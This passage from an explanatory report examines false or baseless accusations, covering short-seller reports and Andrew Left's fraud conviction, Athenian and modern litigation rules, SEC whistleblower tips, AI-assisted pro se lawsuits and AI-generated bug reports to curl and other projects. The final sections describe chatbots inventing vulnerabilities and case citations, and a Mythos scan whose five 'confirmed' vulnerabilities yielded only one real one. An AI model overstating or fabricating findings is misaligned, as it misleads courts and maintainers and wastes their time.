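None of this tests whether the articles were false. Mitts says that he studied "analysis pieces by short sellers rather than factually false articles", and that even the SkyTides article contained no obvious false statement of fact. A rebound shows that investors were willing to pay more a few days later than just after publication. This can happen after a true report if investors overreact to it. For example, a company's share price might fall from $20 to $17 when a report correctly reveals that it overstated its profits, then settle at $19.

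Short sellers have to buy shares to close their positions, which can also cause a rebound. In a short squeeze, a rising price forces some of them to buy to limit their losses, which pushes the price up further and forces others to buy. In the best-known case, small investors drove shares in the retailer GameStop from $20 to $483 in early 2021, and the short-selling firm Citron Research lost $20 million in a night, according to the Chinese commentary account 大猫财经Pro (2026) in *中概股杀手，5年收割散户1.4亿，空头大佬估计得牢底坐穿了*. Such a rise is weak evidence of whether the short sellers' criticisms were correct. Call buying during a rebound is also ambiguous, since a trader who expects a squeeze would buy calls even if the report were true.

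A false report can also do lasting damage. In July 2018 a Seeking Alpha author called Rota Fortunae accused Farmland Partners, which owns American farmland, of misleading investors about its loans and said it risked insolvency. The shares fell 39% in a day and stayed below their earlier price for more than a year. A test for a rebound within five days would have missed this case.

Farmland Partners sued and identified the author as Quinton Mathews, a researcher in Texas. In a June 2021 settlement, he acknowledged that the article contained false allegations and agreed to pay the company several times what he had made from it. His admission is much better evidence of a false report than a price chart, but it took three years and a lawsuit to obtain. Block says Farmland Partners is one of the companies that have employed Mitts as a consultant.

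In 2018, the SEC also took the fund manager Gregory Lemelson to court, accusing him of making false claims about Ligand Pharmaceuticals to increase the value of his short position. A jury later found him liable for some of the statements. *Short and Distort*, Mitts's summary of his study for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes the case and explains that similar ones are hard to bring against pseudonymous authors, who often publish murky opinions instead of definite claims. Proving that an author meant to deceive is also difficult without knowing who the author is.

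### Short reports that exposed fraud

Some short sellers' reports have correctly identified frauds that auditors and regulators had missed. In June 2011 Muddy Waters accused Sino-Forest, a Chinese timber company listed in Toronto, of greatly exaggerating its assets. The company filed for bankruptcy protection the next year, and in 2017 the Ontario Securities Commission found that it had committed fraud. According to 大猫财经Pro, the software company Longtop was delisted and dissolved 173 days after a report by Citron.

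Mitts also cites research finding that short selling on one day predicts negative news on the next, and other work finding that legal restrictions on short selling make share prices less accurate. This research covers all short sellers, most of whom publish nothing, so it doesn't show what proportion of published reports are true. Block's finding that prices did not rebound after articles by disclosed short sellers is more relevant, but it has the same weakness as Mitts's test, because both use the market's opinion as a measure of truth.

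A company's later collapse does not prove that an earlier report about it was accurate. In 2012, Citron published a report attacking the Chinese property developer Evergrande. A Hong Kong tribunal penalised Citron's founder, Andrew Left, over the report and barred him from the city's markets for five years. Evergrande defaulted in 2021. Left may have been right that the company was in danger and still have published claims he couldn't support.

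### The conviction of Andrew Left

On 1 June 2026 a Los Angeles jury convicted Left of 13 of 17 securities fraud counts, one for a fraudulent scheme and 12 for particular trades. The jury acquitted him over his trades in four companies. He made at least $21 million in profit between 2018 and 2023, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Central District of California in *Founder of Citron Research Found Guilty of Scheming to Manipulate Stock Market* (2026).

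Mitts had counted Citron among the authors who used their real names, and Left's alleged scheme relied on his reputation rather than a disposable identity. According to the Miami Herald, prosecutors argued that his followers had to believe he was putting his own money behind his advice. In the scheme they described, he would state a position and a target price, then close the position long before the share reached the target. The Justice Department said he placed the orders to close it before he published.

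In one of the trades, Left bet that a price would rise. In November 2018 he bought call options on the chip company Nvidia that would expire three days later. He then announced "Citron buys $NVDA" and predicted that the shares, which were trading at about $143.64, would reach $165 before they fell to $120. Less than two hours later, he sold everything he had bought before the announcement and made at least $960,000. The shares were then at $150 to $151, about a third of the way to his target.

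On another occasion, he said on CNBC that a company was a fraud and that he had covered only a "small size" of his short position. He had closed most of it earlier that day. This false statement about his own position would have misled viewers even if the company really was a fraud.

The law firm Fenwick notes in *Criminal Conviction of Activist Short Seller Andrew Left Signals New Era* that the government did not base its case on Left's reports being untrue, and that regulators later pursued some of his targets for fraudulent practices. It calls the case the first successful criminal prosecution of an activist short seller to focus on his trading instead of the truth of his research. Left testified that he believed everything he wrote, according to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*. The jury could accept that and still convict him of misleading people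 about his trades.

Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over 'Unusual' Courtroom Error* (2026) reported that the jury had filled in an old verdict form and also found Left guilty of lying to a federal agent, a charge that was not part of the trial. He asked for a mistrial. Judge Virginia Phillips scheduled sentencing for 31 August 2026. The scheme count alone carries a maximum of 25 years in prison. Left said he would appeal.

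### What a short seller has to disclose

Left's publications warned that he might trade at any time. In Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left's Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* (2026), Edwin Dorsey, a former newsletter publisher who attended most of the trial, says prosecutors responded that Left had said he *may* trade when he knew he *would*. The judge's instructions allowed the jury to treat the warning as a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

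Block thinks this was an error. The idea comes from a Supreme Court case about Omnicare, which had left facts out of a formal statement to investors. Block argues that Citron was not selling its own shares and had no special duty to its readers. Left's lawyer had made a similar argument in a separate SEC civil case. BNN Bloomberg's *Short Seller Andrew Left Previews Defense in Skirmish Over 3000 Extra Words* (2024) quotes him as saying that the SEC had never before claimed that a publisher of truthful information must also disclose a private trading strategy.

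The judge in the civil case, Sherilyn Peace Garnett, refused to dismiss it. She held that people who announce their positions for investors to follow have "a duty to tell the whole truth" about an intention to trade against their published targets, Stempel reported for Reuters. On this view, a critic who says nothing about his position might have no such duty, which could give short sellers a reason to reveal less. Readers would then have no warning that the critic profits if they believe him.

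Short sellers began to change their disclosures after prosecutors charged Left in 2024. Muddy Waters used to say it intended to begin covering "a substantial majority" of its short positions on publication, and has since added "possibly all". Kerrisdale Capital told readers to assume it had shorted "lots and lots" of shares just before publishing and would buy "lots and lots" back right after.

Such warnings protect the firm better than they inform the reader. If every report carries the same warning, readers can't use it to tell whether an author expects the price to reach $5 or has already placed an order to buy at $17. Publishing the order would be more useful. In February 2020, Mitts and 11 other law professors asked the SEC to require short sellers who disclose a position to update the disclosure when the position or their intentions change. They also asked it to clarify that closing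 a position rapidly after a report can be fraud if the short seller hadn't disclosed a specific intention to do so.

Disclosure might also reduce what an honest critic earns. Suppose a researcher spends $100,000 uncovering a real fraud and shorts 100,000 shares. If the price falls by $3 when she publishes, she makes a profit of $200,000. If her disclosure makes readers so suspicious that the price falls by only $1 before she closes her position, she only breaks even and may not investigate next time. However, Mitts cites a 2017 study by Campbell, DeAngelis and Moon which found that investors did not take a disclosed position as a sign of bias. If that also holds for a disclosed plan to close the position quickly, honest critics would lose less by disclosing.

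Left told Semafor that people did not understand how important his case was to free speech (*Short seller Andrew Left will appeal fraud conviction*). Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers* (2026) described the verdict as a threat to short selling in general. Caixin's *中概股猎手莱夫特的明暗人生* (2026) argues that exposing a company's risks is a legitimate service to the market, but misleading the public and hiding positions for a quick profit is not.

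A critic can avoid statements like the one on CNBC without giving up any true criticism. The conviction over half-truths is more likely to discourage honest critics, because Left's published warning did not protect him. That conviction also does little to stop a fabricator who describes his trades accurately, since prosecutors would still have to prove that his report was false. According to Institutional Investor, some investors were waiting in late August 2026 to see whether the conviction would survive an appeal before deciding whether to keep their money with activist short sellers.

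## How do courts and whistleblower programmes handle baseless claims?

Government lawyers decided whether to charge Andrew Left. In classical Athens, volunteers made most such decisions. A citizen could bring a public case against anyone he accused of breaking the law, and in some kinds of case he received a share of the fine if he won. Athenians called people who abused this right to make money "sycophants".

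In ancient Athens, a public case took a whole day, and at least 501 citizens acted as judges and voted on the verdict. According to Harris's *The Penalty for Frivolous Prosecutions in Athenian Law* (1999), a prosecutor who won less than a fifth of the votes had to pay 1,000 drachmas and lost the right to bring certain cases in future. With 501 judges, he needed 101 votes to escape the penalty. A judge earned half a drachma a day, so the fine equalled 2,000 days of a judge's pay.

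The rule punished only hopeless cases. A prosecutor who lost by 300 votes to 201 paid nothing, so an honest accuser with an uncertain case had less to fear than under a rule that penalised every acquittal. The accused also didn't have to prove anything about the prosecutor's motives.

Eighteenth-century English law also relied on private prosecutors, but a victim of a baseless charge had to sue his accuser and prove that the accuser had no reasonable cause. Few victims sued. Harris cites research by Douglas Hay, who found no suits for malicious prosecution among more than 3,000 civil cases from four sample years between 1740 and 1815.

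Historians disagree about how severe the Athenian penalty was in practice. M. H. Hansen argued that a failed prosecutor lost only the right to bring the same type of case, and that Athenians often ignored even this ban. He counted at least fifteen prosecutors who dropped a public case without punishment and only four whom the city punished. Harris thinks Hansen misread many of the fifteen. In his view, the law let a prosecutor formally withdraw a charge at a preliminary hearing, and penalised only those who abandoned a case without doing so. Two men who had withdrawn charges later said so in court testimony, which they would hardly have done if withdrawing were illegal.

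Most scholars agree with Hansen on the scope of the ban, according to Wallace's *Withdrawing Graphai in Ancient Athens*. Harris (2019) argued in *The Crown Trial and Athenian Legal Procedure in Public Cases* that the prosecutor lost the right to bring any public case.

If Harris is right about withdrawals, a sycophant could avoid the penalty by charging someone and then accepting money to withdraw before trial. In one court speech, an opponent accuses a man named Theocrines of dropping a charge for 200 drachmas and offering to drop another for 1,000. The speaker may be biased, but the historian D. Harvey lists 34 examples of such payments. Athens could have required every charge to go to trial, but each trial cost the city about 250 drachmas in judges' pay. Instead, it let people prosecute sycophants for bringing false charges to extort money.

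The fine also did not apply to every accusation. Isaeus's speech *On The Estate Of Pyrrhus* (1927) mentions accusations before one official, the archon, that carried no fine even if the accuser won no votes. The Center for Hellenic Studies' *Discussion Series* on Athenian law concludes that none of the city's measures could completely stop a creative litigant.

### Why a hopeless lawsuit can earn a settlement

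An innocent Athenian might have paid a sycophant because he feared losing at trial, but a modern company may settle a lawsuit it is certain to win, as in the earlier example, if defending it would cost more than settling. Rosenberg and Shavell (1985), in *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value*, show that this can happen even when both sides know that the plaintiff would never go to trial. The defendant still has to respond, because a defendant who ignores a lawsuit usually loses automatically, by default judgment.

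In their example, a plaintiff demands $1,000 in a case that he has a 1% chance of winning. Filing costs him $25 and going through a trial would cost him another $100. A trial would win him only $10 on average, so he has no intention of going that far. He offers to settle for $180. The defendant has three options:

- Pay the $180.
- Ignore the lawsuit and lose $1,000 by default.
- Spend $200 on a defence, after which the plaintiff withdraws.

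The defendant's cheapest option is to pay, which leaves the plaintiff with a profit of $155. The plaintiff could have demanded anything up to $200. In general, a plaintiff with a hopeless case can obtain the defendant's cost of defence or the amount he is suing for, whichever is smaller. He will sue whenever filing costs less than that.

Defendants who face many similar lawsuits are in a better position. Suppose 1,000 people file related claims against a company, which can prepare the facts common to all of them for $20,000 and answer each claim for another $50. The defence then costs $70 per claim, so no plaintiff can extract more than $70. A company may also fight a claim at a loss to discourage later plaintiffs.

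The same mechanism helps some people with good cases. Suppose a plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning $300, but a trial would cost her $250. Her expected award is $210, less than the cost of a trial, so she wouldn't go to trial, and a defendant who could answer her claim for free would offer her nothing. If answering costs the defendant $200, she can settle for up to that amount. Remedies that remove the nuisance value of false claims therefore tend to remove her settlement too.

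Rosenberg and Shavell later proposed letting defendants bar settlement in advance, so that a plaintiff would have nothing to gain from a suit he would not take to trial. Sichelman, in *Why Barring Settlement Bars Legitimate Suits*, objected that this would also stop legitimate suits. The example of the plaintiff with the $300 claim shows how this could happen.

### When the defendant can't tell weak claims from strong ones

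Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, doubted that defence costs explained every suit brought only to extract a settlement, because the defendant often has to spend very little before the plaintiff must start spending too. He proposed that the defendant may instead pay because he doesn't know whether the plaintiff is bluffing. For example, only the plaintiff may know how badly he was hurt.

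In Bebchuk's model, the defendant makes a single settlement offer, and the plaintiff accepts it, goes to trial or drops the case. A claim is weak if it isn't worth taking to trial, either because it is false or the damages are too small. A plaintiff with a weak claim will accept any offer, while one with a strong claim will accept only an offer at least equal to what he expects to gain from a trial after his own costs.

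Suppose strong claims are worth between nothing and $100,000 to the plaintiffs, spread evenly, and a trial costs the two sides $60,000 in total. The defendant's best offer then depends on how many claims are weak:

| Share of claims that are weak | Defendant's best offer | Share of strong claims that go to trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $60,000 | 40% |
| 20% | $35,000 | 65% |
| 30% | About $17,000 | 83% |
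| 40% | Nothing | 100% |

In one example, 20 of 100 plaintiffs have weak claims. An offer of $35,000 attracts all 20 and another 28 whose claims are strong. Raising the offer by $1,000 would cost the defendant $48,000 more, because all 48 would receive the increase. It would also persuade an average of 0.8 more plaintiffs to settle, saving $60,000 each, or $48,000 in total. A higher offer would therefore cost more than it saved.

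Bluffing stops being profitable once weak claims are common enough, but by then nobody can get a settlement. Bluffers shift much of the cost onto plaintiffs with strong claims, who receive lower offers and must go to trial more often.

Bebchuk suggests that discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, makes it harder to bluff with a baseless claim. But Rosenberg and Shavell point out that a party can also use discovery to impose costs on an opponent and so obtain a better settlement.

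### How accurately malpractice claims are settled

These models show that baseless claims can pay, but not how often they do. *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006) examined 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. Doctors read each file and judged whether the patient had been injured and whether a medical error had caused the injury.

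They found no error in 37% of the claims and no injury in a further 3%. Insurers or courts awarded money in 28% of the claims that involved an injury but no error, compared with 73% of those that involved an error. Overall, 27% of claims ended in the wrong result. Mistaken refusals to pay (16% of claims) were more common than mistaken payments (about 10%).

In terms of the earlier formula, the base rate was about 62%, and 81% of the claims that earned money were sound.

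The base rate may be high partly because many American plaintiffs' lawyers work for a share of the winnings. Lawyers say this gives them a reason to avoid meritless cases, since they earn nothing if they lose.

Claims without errors accounted for 16% of the money spent on compensation and defence, or 13% if close calls are left out. Even claims that involved real errors were expensive to resolve, because lawyers, experts and courts cost another 54 cents for every dollar that patients received.

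Few of the unfounded claims look like the hopeless suits in Rosenberg and Shavell's example. The average payment on an unfounded claim that succeeded was $313,205, about six times the average cost of defending a claim, $52,521. A defendant who was sure of winning would not normally pay that much. A few very large payments may have raised the average, but insurers were probably unsure of winning many of these cases.

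Patients may have had doubts too. Studdert and colleagues say that before making a claim, a patient or lawyer can find it hard to learn what happened. In an interview published by the Harvard Risk Management Foundation's *Legal Report Rational Court Results for Med mal*, Studdert said his team tried to avoid calling the claims frivolous. The study therefore measures false alarms, and nobody knows how many were fabricated.

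The reviewers' judgements were also imperfect. When a second doctor reviewed 148 of the files, the two reviewers agreed fairly well about errors in surgery but less well about missed diagnoses. Reviewers could also see whether each claim had been paid, which may have influenced them despite instructions to ignore it. If so, the study overstates how often the outcome was right.

### Making the loser pay

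In most American lawsuits, each side pays its own lawyers, while under the English rule the loser pays for both sides. Ancient Athens had a mild version of the English rule for private disputes. The loser reimbursed the winner's court fee, and some unsuccessful plaintiffs paid a sixth of what they had claimed.

The English rule, under which the loser pays the winner's legal costs, eliminates nuisance suits in Rosenberg and Shavell's model. If a plaintiff with a 1% chance of winning withdraws, he has to repay the $200 the defendant spent answering the lawsuit. Answering then costs the defendant nothing, so he refuses to settle.

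The rule also affects honest plaintiffs, depending on how certain they are of winning. Suppose that a trial costs the plaintiff $100 and the defendant $200, as before:

- A plaintiff with a 50% chance of winning $250 would go to trial under the American rule, because she expects to win $125 and spend $100. Under the English rule, she has a 50% chance of paying $300, an average of $150, so she gives up.
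- A plaintiff with a 90% chance of winning $100 would not go to trial under the American rule, because she expects to win $90 and spend $100. Under the English rule, she expects to pay only $30, so a trial is worthwhile.

With these costs, the English rule makes plaintiffs more willing to go to trial if their chance of winning is above two in three and less willing if it is below. This protects innocent defendants, but it also discourages plaintiffs whose claims are true and hard to prove.

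Florida tried the English rule for medical malpractice suits between 1980 and 1985. Hughes and Snyder (1995), in *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules*, found that plaintiffs under the rule won more often at trial and received larger awards and settlements. They took this as evidence that the rule had discouraged weak claims. The larger settlements are ambiguous evidence, since a defendant who is likely to lose will offer more if he would also have to pay the plaintiff's lawyers. The higher success rate at trial is better evidence, although it doesn't show how many true but uncertain claims the rule discouraged along with the false ones.

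The English rule, which makes the loser pay the winner's legal costs, does little to deter a plaintiff who has no money. The million-dollar sanction in Buccirossi and colleagues' whistleblower model has the same weakness.

### Demanding evidence at the start

Courts can also require more evidence before a case goes ahead. Since 1995, Congress has required this of investors who sue companies for securities fraud. Their first filing must state specific facts that strongly suggest an intent to deceive, and they usually can't obtain the company's documents until a judge rules that the filing is sufficient. This reduces the nuisance value of a weak case, because the company can seek dismissal before it spends heavily on discovery.

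The best evidence of fraud is often inside the company, which makes it hard for investors to obtain before they sue. Choi, Nelson and Pritchard (2009), in *The Screening Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act*, compared lawsuits from before and after the Act. They found no evidence that it had discouraged the kind of suit that used to settle for a nuisance sum. But it did seem to discourage the kind that used to earn more, especially when investors had no hard evidence at the outset, such as a company's correction of its own accounts.

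A settlement does not prove fraud, so some of the lost suits may have been unfounded. But the standard appears to have selected claims by how much evidence was already public. A false accusation against a company that has just corrected its accounts could meet it more easily than a true accusation against a company that has hidden its fraud well.

### Repeat claimants at the SEC

The SEC's whistleblower programme pays people between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their information leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. A false tip earns nothing unless the SEC acts on it and wins, so a fabricator can't get the kind of nuisance settlement that a baseless lawsuit can bring.

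The SEC publishes its successful cases and anyone can apply for an award, so people can ask for a share of the money from a case they had nothing to do with. If someone makes three or more applications that the SEC finds frivolous or unconnected to the case, it can permanently bar them from the programme. It barred five people in the year to September 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). In the same year, it denied awards to 275 people and granted them to 48, who received a total of about $60 million.

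Most denials are probably not for dishonesty. The SEC also turns people down if they came forward only after it had contacted them, or if its staff never used their information. The SEC granted 65 awards worth more than $158 million the following year (Smoak, 2026, *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*).

Award applications are a small part of the SEC whistleblower programme's work. The SEC received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people. They had sent about 7,000 in 2023 and 14,000 in 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*. If sorting each tip took ten minutes, their 2025 tips would have taken about 2,000 hours.

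Barring people who file frivolous award applications doesn't reduce this burden, since someone can send thousands of tips without applying for an award. A bar on payments also wouldn't deter a person who isn't writing for money. The SEC could reduce the burden by grouping tips from the same sender, but that would be much harder if as many tips came from 12,000 different people.

### Lawsuits written with AI

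Language models have made it much easier for people to sue without a lawyer, or "pro se". According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), pro se plaintiffs in the United States filed an average of about 23,000 federal lawsuits a year between 2005 and 2022. They filed 31,478 in 2024, 41,490 in 2025 and 29,323 in 2026 by May.

In *Pro Se Automation*, Anand Shah and Joshua Levy studied more than 4.5 million civil cases that did not involve prisoners. They report that the share of cases without a lawyer rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The growth was in types of case that rely on formulaic documents, not in complex ones. In 2025, cases without a lawyer added 158% more documents and other entries to each court's records in their first 180 days than before AI. That increase was faster than the growth in the number of lawsuits, so each one seems to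 be making more work.

It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Shah and Levy ran detection software on 1,600 complaints, the documents that begin a lawsuit. The share it flagged as AI-written rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls such software a suspect research method and says the study neglected other causes, such as the economy.

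Even if the software is accurate, the complaints it flagged can't account for the whole increase. There were 41,490 lawsuits in 2025, about 18,500 more than the old average. If AI wrote 18% of the 2025 complaints and none of those lawsuits would have been filed without it, that would explain about 7,500 of the extra lawsuits. However, people may also use a chatbot to decide whether to sue and then write the complaint themselves, which the software wouldn't detect.

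*The New Pro Se* (2026) found that flagged complaints were substantially more likely than others to come from people with no earlier lawsuits on record, so the new plaintiffs don't seem to be mainly habitual litigants. A rule aimed at repeat offenders, like the SEC's, would therefore miss many of them.

Lawsuits filed by people without lawyers have become more common, but not necessarily weaker. Shah and Levy found no increase in how often courts dismissed them, according to AI Directory's *AI Tools Driving More Self Represented Court Cases US* (2026). But people without lawyers already did very badly, losing 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to a study cited in the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Levy says it is still very rare for one to win, as quoted in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

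If the 96% figure still holds, the increase from 23,000 lawsuits to 41,490 would eventually produce about 740 more wins and 17,750 more losses. Not all of those losses would come from baseless claims, because a person with a good case can lose by not knowing the rules. AI may help with that. Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, has seen better complaints and better-informed replies to motions to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*.

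Scanlon also described a brief that seemed to make sense until she found that it cited nonexistent cases. An invented precedent does not mean the accusation is invented too, since a plaintiff whose employer did mistreat her may still submit a false citation. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but having to check every citation is adding to the work of judges and defence lawyers.

TechRound's *AI Gave Everyone a Lawyer. Now the Courts Are Drowning* reports that courts have fined at least 24 litigants without lawyers over their use of AI since the second half of 2023. One had to pay $1,500 in March 2026 for complaints that cited fabricated cases. People without lawyers file more than 40,000 lawsuits a year, so the risk of a fine is probably too small to make many of them check their citations.

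In Rosenberg and Shavell's model, cheaper litigation might help sound claims more than hopeless ones. The earlier plaintiff with a 70% chance of winning $300 could settle for only $200 because a trial would have cost her $250. If AI reduces that cost to $100, she can credibly threaten to go to trial, and the defendant will pay up to the full $300. The plaintiff with a 1% chance of winning $1,000 gains much less. Even if a trial cost him only $5, the most he could obtain would rise from $200 to $210.

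Cheaper filing does make more hopeless claims worth bringing, though, and each still costs the defendant $200 to answer. If AI also cut that cost to $50, the most a hopeless claim could earn would fall to about $60. So far, however, defence lawyers' work is getting more expensive because they have to check AI-written filings.

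## What happened to bug bounties when reports became cheap to write?

Many of the people who check reports of security bugs are volunteers, unlike defence lawyers, who can charge their clients for checking an AI-written lawsuit. Bounties reward reports of vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could use to do things like steal data or take over a computer. The reporter normally sends the details privately so that the maintainers, the programmers who look after the software, can fix the bug before attackers learn about it.

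The best-documented case is curl, a free tool and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and still leads it. In *The pressure*, he writes that curl has perhaps thirty billion installations, in everything from phones to cars. He has published detailed figures about curl's bounty, though he and his team also decide which reports count as vulnerabilities.

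### Why one report can take hours to disprove

A bug report is easy to check if it includes an input that triggers the bug. If it only describes the bug, then to reject the report the maintainers have to convince themselves that no input could trigger it, which is close to proving that part of the program correct.

In December 2023, a user reported a buffer overflow in curl, an error in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. He wrote in good English and proposed a fix. Stenberg read the code three times in nineteen minutes, found no overflow and asked where it was. The user's replies contained more invented details, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

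Reporters can also fake a demonstration. In May 2025, one sent what looked like output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), an account of a talk by Stenberg, the debugger session was fake and the function the reporter blamed did not exist in curl. A demonstration therefore saves the maintainers work only if they can run it themselves.

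Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour each, and sometimes for up to three hours each, which comes to between 1.5 and 12 person-hours. Eight such reports had arrived in the previous week, so by his figures they took at least 12 person-hours. Some members of the team might have only three hours a week for curl.

### How curl's bounty failed

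The bounty began in April 2019, with rewards from $500 for a minor vulnerability to $10,000 for a critical one. By January 2024 the project had received 415 reports. Of these, 64 (15%) described vulnerabilities, 77 (19%) were mostly about ordinary bugs, and the other 66% described neither. Most reports were already wrong, but Stenberg could usually recognise them quickly.

In 2025, the share of reports that the team confirmed fell below 5%. In July, Stenberg classed about 20% of that year's submissions as "AI slop", meaning worthless AI-generated reports. By February 2026, he put the slop share at 30% to 70% and said the exact rate was hard to assess (Stenberg 2026, *Open Source Security in spite of AI*). During one week in December 2025, the team received twelve reports through the platform HackerOne and confirmed none of them (Stenberg 2025, *Daniel's week*, 20 December).

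Many of these reporters were probably sincere. Stenberg thinks they believed chatbot output that described a vulnerability. The chatbot had made up the flaw, and they reported it without checking. As in Laszka and colleagues' model of bug hunters, a bounty encourages people to submit unchecked reports even when nobody intends to deceive.

Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. Three or four said they had, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned people who sent slop, but they could open a new account the next day. HackerOne lowers a user's reputation score after a rejected report, but that means little to someone who can just open another account. Publicly ridiculing the worst reporters discouraged some people, but too few.

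Others urged Stenberg to charge a fee for each report. He objected that international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people who had found real vulnerabilities. A fee also seemed hostile for a project meant to be open to everyone. A small fee might not have deterred people from sending unchecked reports anyway. A report with a one in twenty chance of earning $500 is worth $25 on average, so a $10 fee would still have left a profit, although the real odds were presumably worse. Stenberg did not rule out a fee in future.

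He decided to stop paying instead. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, after paying out more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

Fewer reports arrived over the next few weeks, but the project had also moved from HackerOne to the code-hosting site GitHub, which may have discouraged some people from reporting. In *Daniel's week* of 12 February 2026, Stenberg said it was too early to draw conclusions, and that some slop had already reached the new inbox. GitHub did not let the team publish rejected reports or label them, so the team returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without offering any money.

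This time the reports were much better. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that the project was getting about twice as many submissions as in 2025, with 15% to 16% confirmed. The slop had not returned when the project went back to HackerOne, so the platform was probably not its main cause. Later in the year, he wrote in *ignore the slop* that slop reports had been practically gone since spring, even though all of the hundreds of reports he had recently received involved AI.

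### False reports in other programmes

Log4j, a widely used library for recording what a program does, also had a bounty. In *Addressing AI-slop in security reports*, Log4j maintainer ppkarwasz (2026) counted 32 reports in the 17 months to November 2025, three of which led to published vulnerabilities. Another 50 arrived in the next three months, raising the monthly average from about two to about 17. Perhaps one in twenty described a legitimate problem, however minor.

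He proposed sorting reports quickly into "serious" and "questionable" and letting the questionable ones wait for weeks or months. He also planned to spend no more than 20% of his Log4j time on them. This limits the time lost to false reports, but a quick sort depends heavily on how a report looks. A language model can make almost anything look serious, and a real vulnerability with a clumsy description could wait for months.

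The Linux kernel has a private mailing list for security reports. Willy Tarreau, a kernel maintainer, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that the list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. That later rose to about ten a week, an increase he attributed entirely to AI slop. Since the beginning of 2026, the list had received five to ten reports a day, and he said most were correct.

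Commercial programmes were still struggling. Bugcrowd, which runs bounties for large companies, said submissions more than quadrupled during three weeks in March 2026 and that most were false or low-quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. The security company Sophos, whose own programme pays up to $80,000, says in *Bug bounties in the Mythos era* that valid reports were always fairly scarce relative to invalid ones and that AI has made the problem dramatically worse.

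GitHub split its bug bounty into public and private programs after a flood of AI-generated reports, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of vulnerabilities in its open-source products because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*.

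### What made curl's reports better?

The curl project stopped paying for bug reports just as AI tools for finding bugs were improving, so its record alone can't show which change affected the reports it received.

Better tools clearly mattered. Reports to the Linux kernel list became mostly correct at about the same time, and curl's decision can't have caused that. When Stenberg asked other maintainers on the social network Mastodon, people from more than twenty projects, including Firefox and Python, said they saw the same trend. The poll was informal, and maintainers with a different experience may not have replied.

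But good tools already existed in 2025. That year, two security researchers used AI analysers from the companies ZeroPath and Aisle to list 809 possible problems in curl. About 15% were real problems that the team fixed, according to *Daniel's week* of 17 October (Stenberg, 2025). Most of these were ordinary bugs, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 5% of bounty reports that described vulnerabilities. Still, Stenberg found few complete false alarms among the issues he first examined. The quality of AI-assisted reports evidently depended on who used the AI and how.

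Some evidence also suggests that payment attracts worse reports. The Apache Software Foundation, which oversees Log4j and many other free programs, received reports through its own unpaid channel and through huntr.com, a site that offers bounties. Most reports now involved AI, but those from huntr.com seemed especially "sloppy", according to the foundation's *huntr.com discontinued*. Better tools can't explain this difference, because the same tools were available to people using either channel. But the foundation gives no counts, and it also had practical complaints about the site.

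Bounties alone don't explain the flood of false reports. HackerOne compared curl with other open-source projects that paid bounties, such as Ruby, Node and Rails. Their report volumes stayed mostly flat or declined slightly while curl's rose sharply. After Stenberg's talk in February, an audience member said reports to their project had increased by 600%, though it had never offered a bounty. Curl's fame may have made it a more obvious target, but Stenberg says he doesn't know why it was affected more than other projects.

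Both changes probably helped. Better tools produced more true reports, and ending the bounty removed the financial reason to send unchecked ones. Honest researchers lost their reward too, yet they sent curl more true reports than before. Some may have wanted the reputation that can come from finding a vulnerability in such a widely used program. A less prominent project might lose more of its honest reporters if it stopped paying.

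### Mythos and the word "confirmed"

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered so good at finding security flaws that it first gave access only to selected organisations. Someone with access scanned curl's code and, on 6 May, sent Stenberg the results, which listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities.

Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours examining the five and accepted one, which was of low severity. They classed another as an ordinary bug. The other three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described.

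According to the scan's description of its method, the model had reread the relevant code before recording each finding. Rereading could confirm how the code behaved, but in three cases it did not establish that the behaviour was a fault. The model did better with smaller claims. It also listed about twenty bugs that it did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false alarms among them.

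A larger scan in November had a similar weakness. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that checks important open-source projects, sent the curl team 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

| Team's verdict | Mythos scan, May 2026 | OSS Scanner, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Neither | 3 | 4 |
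| Total claimed as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

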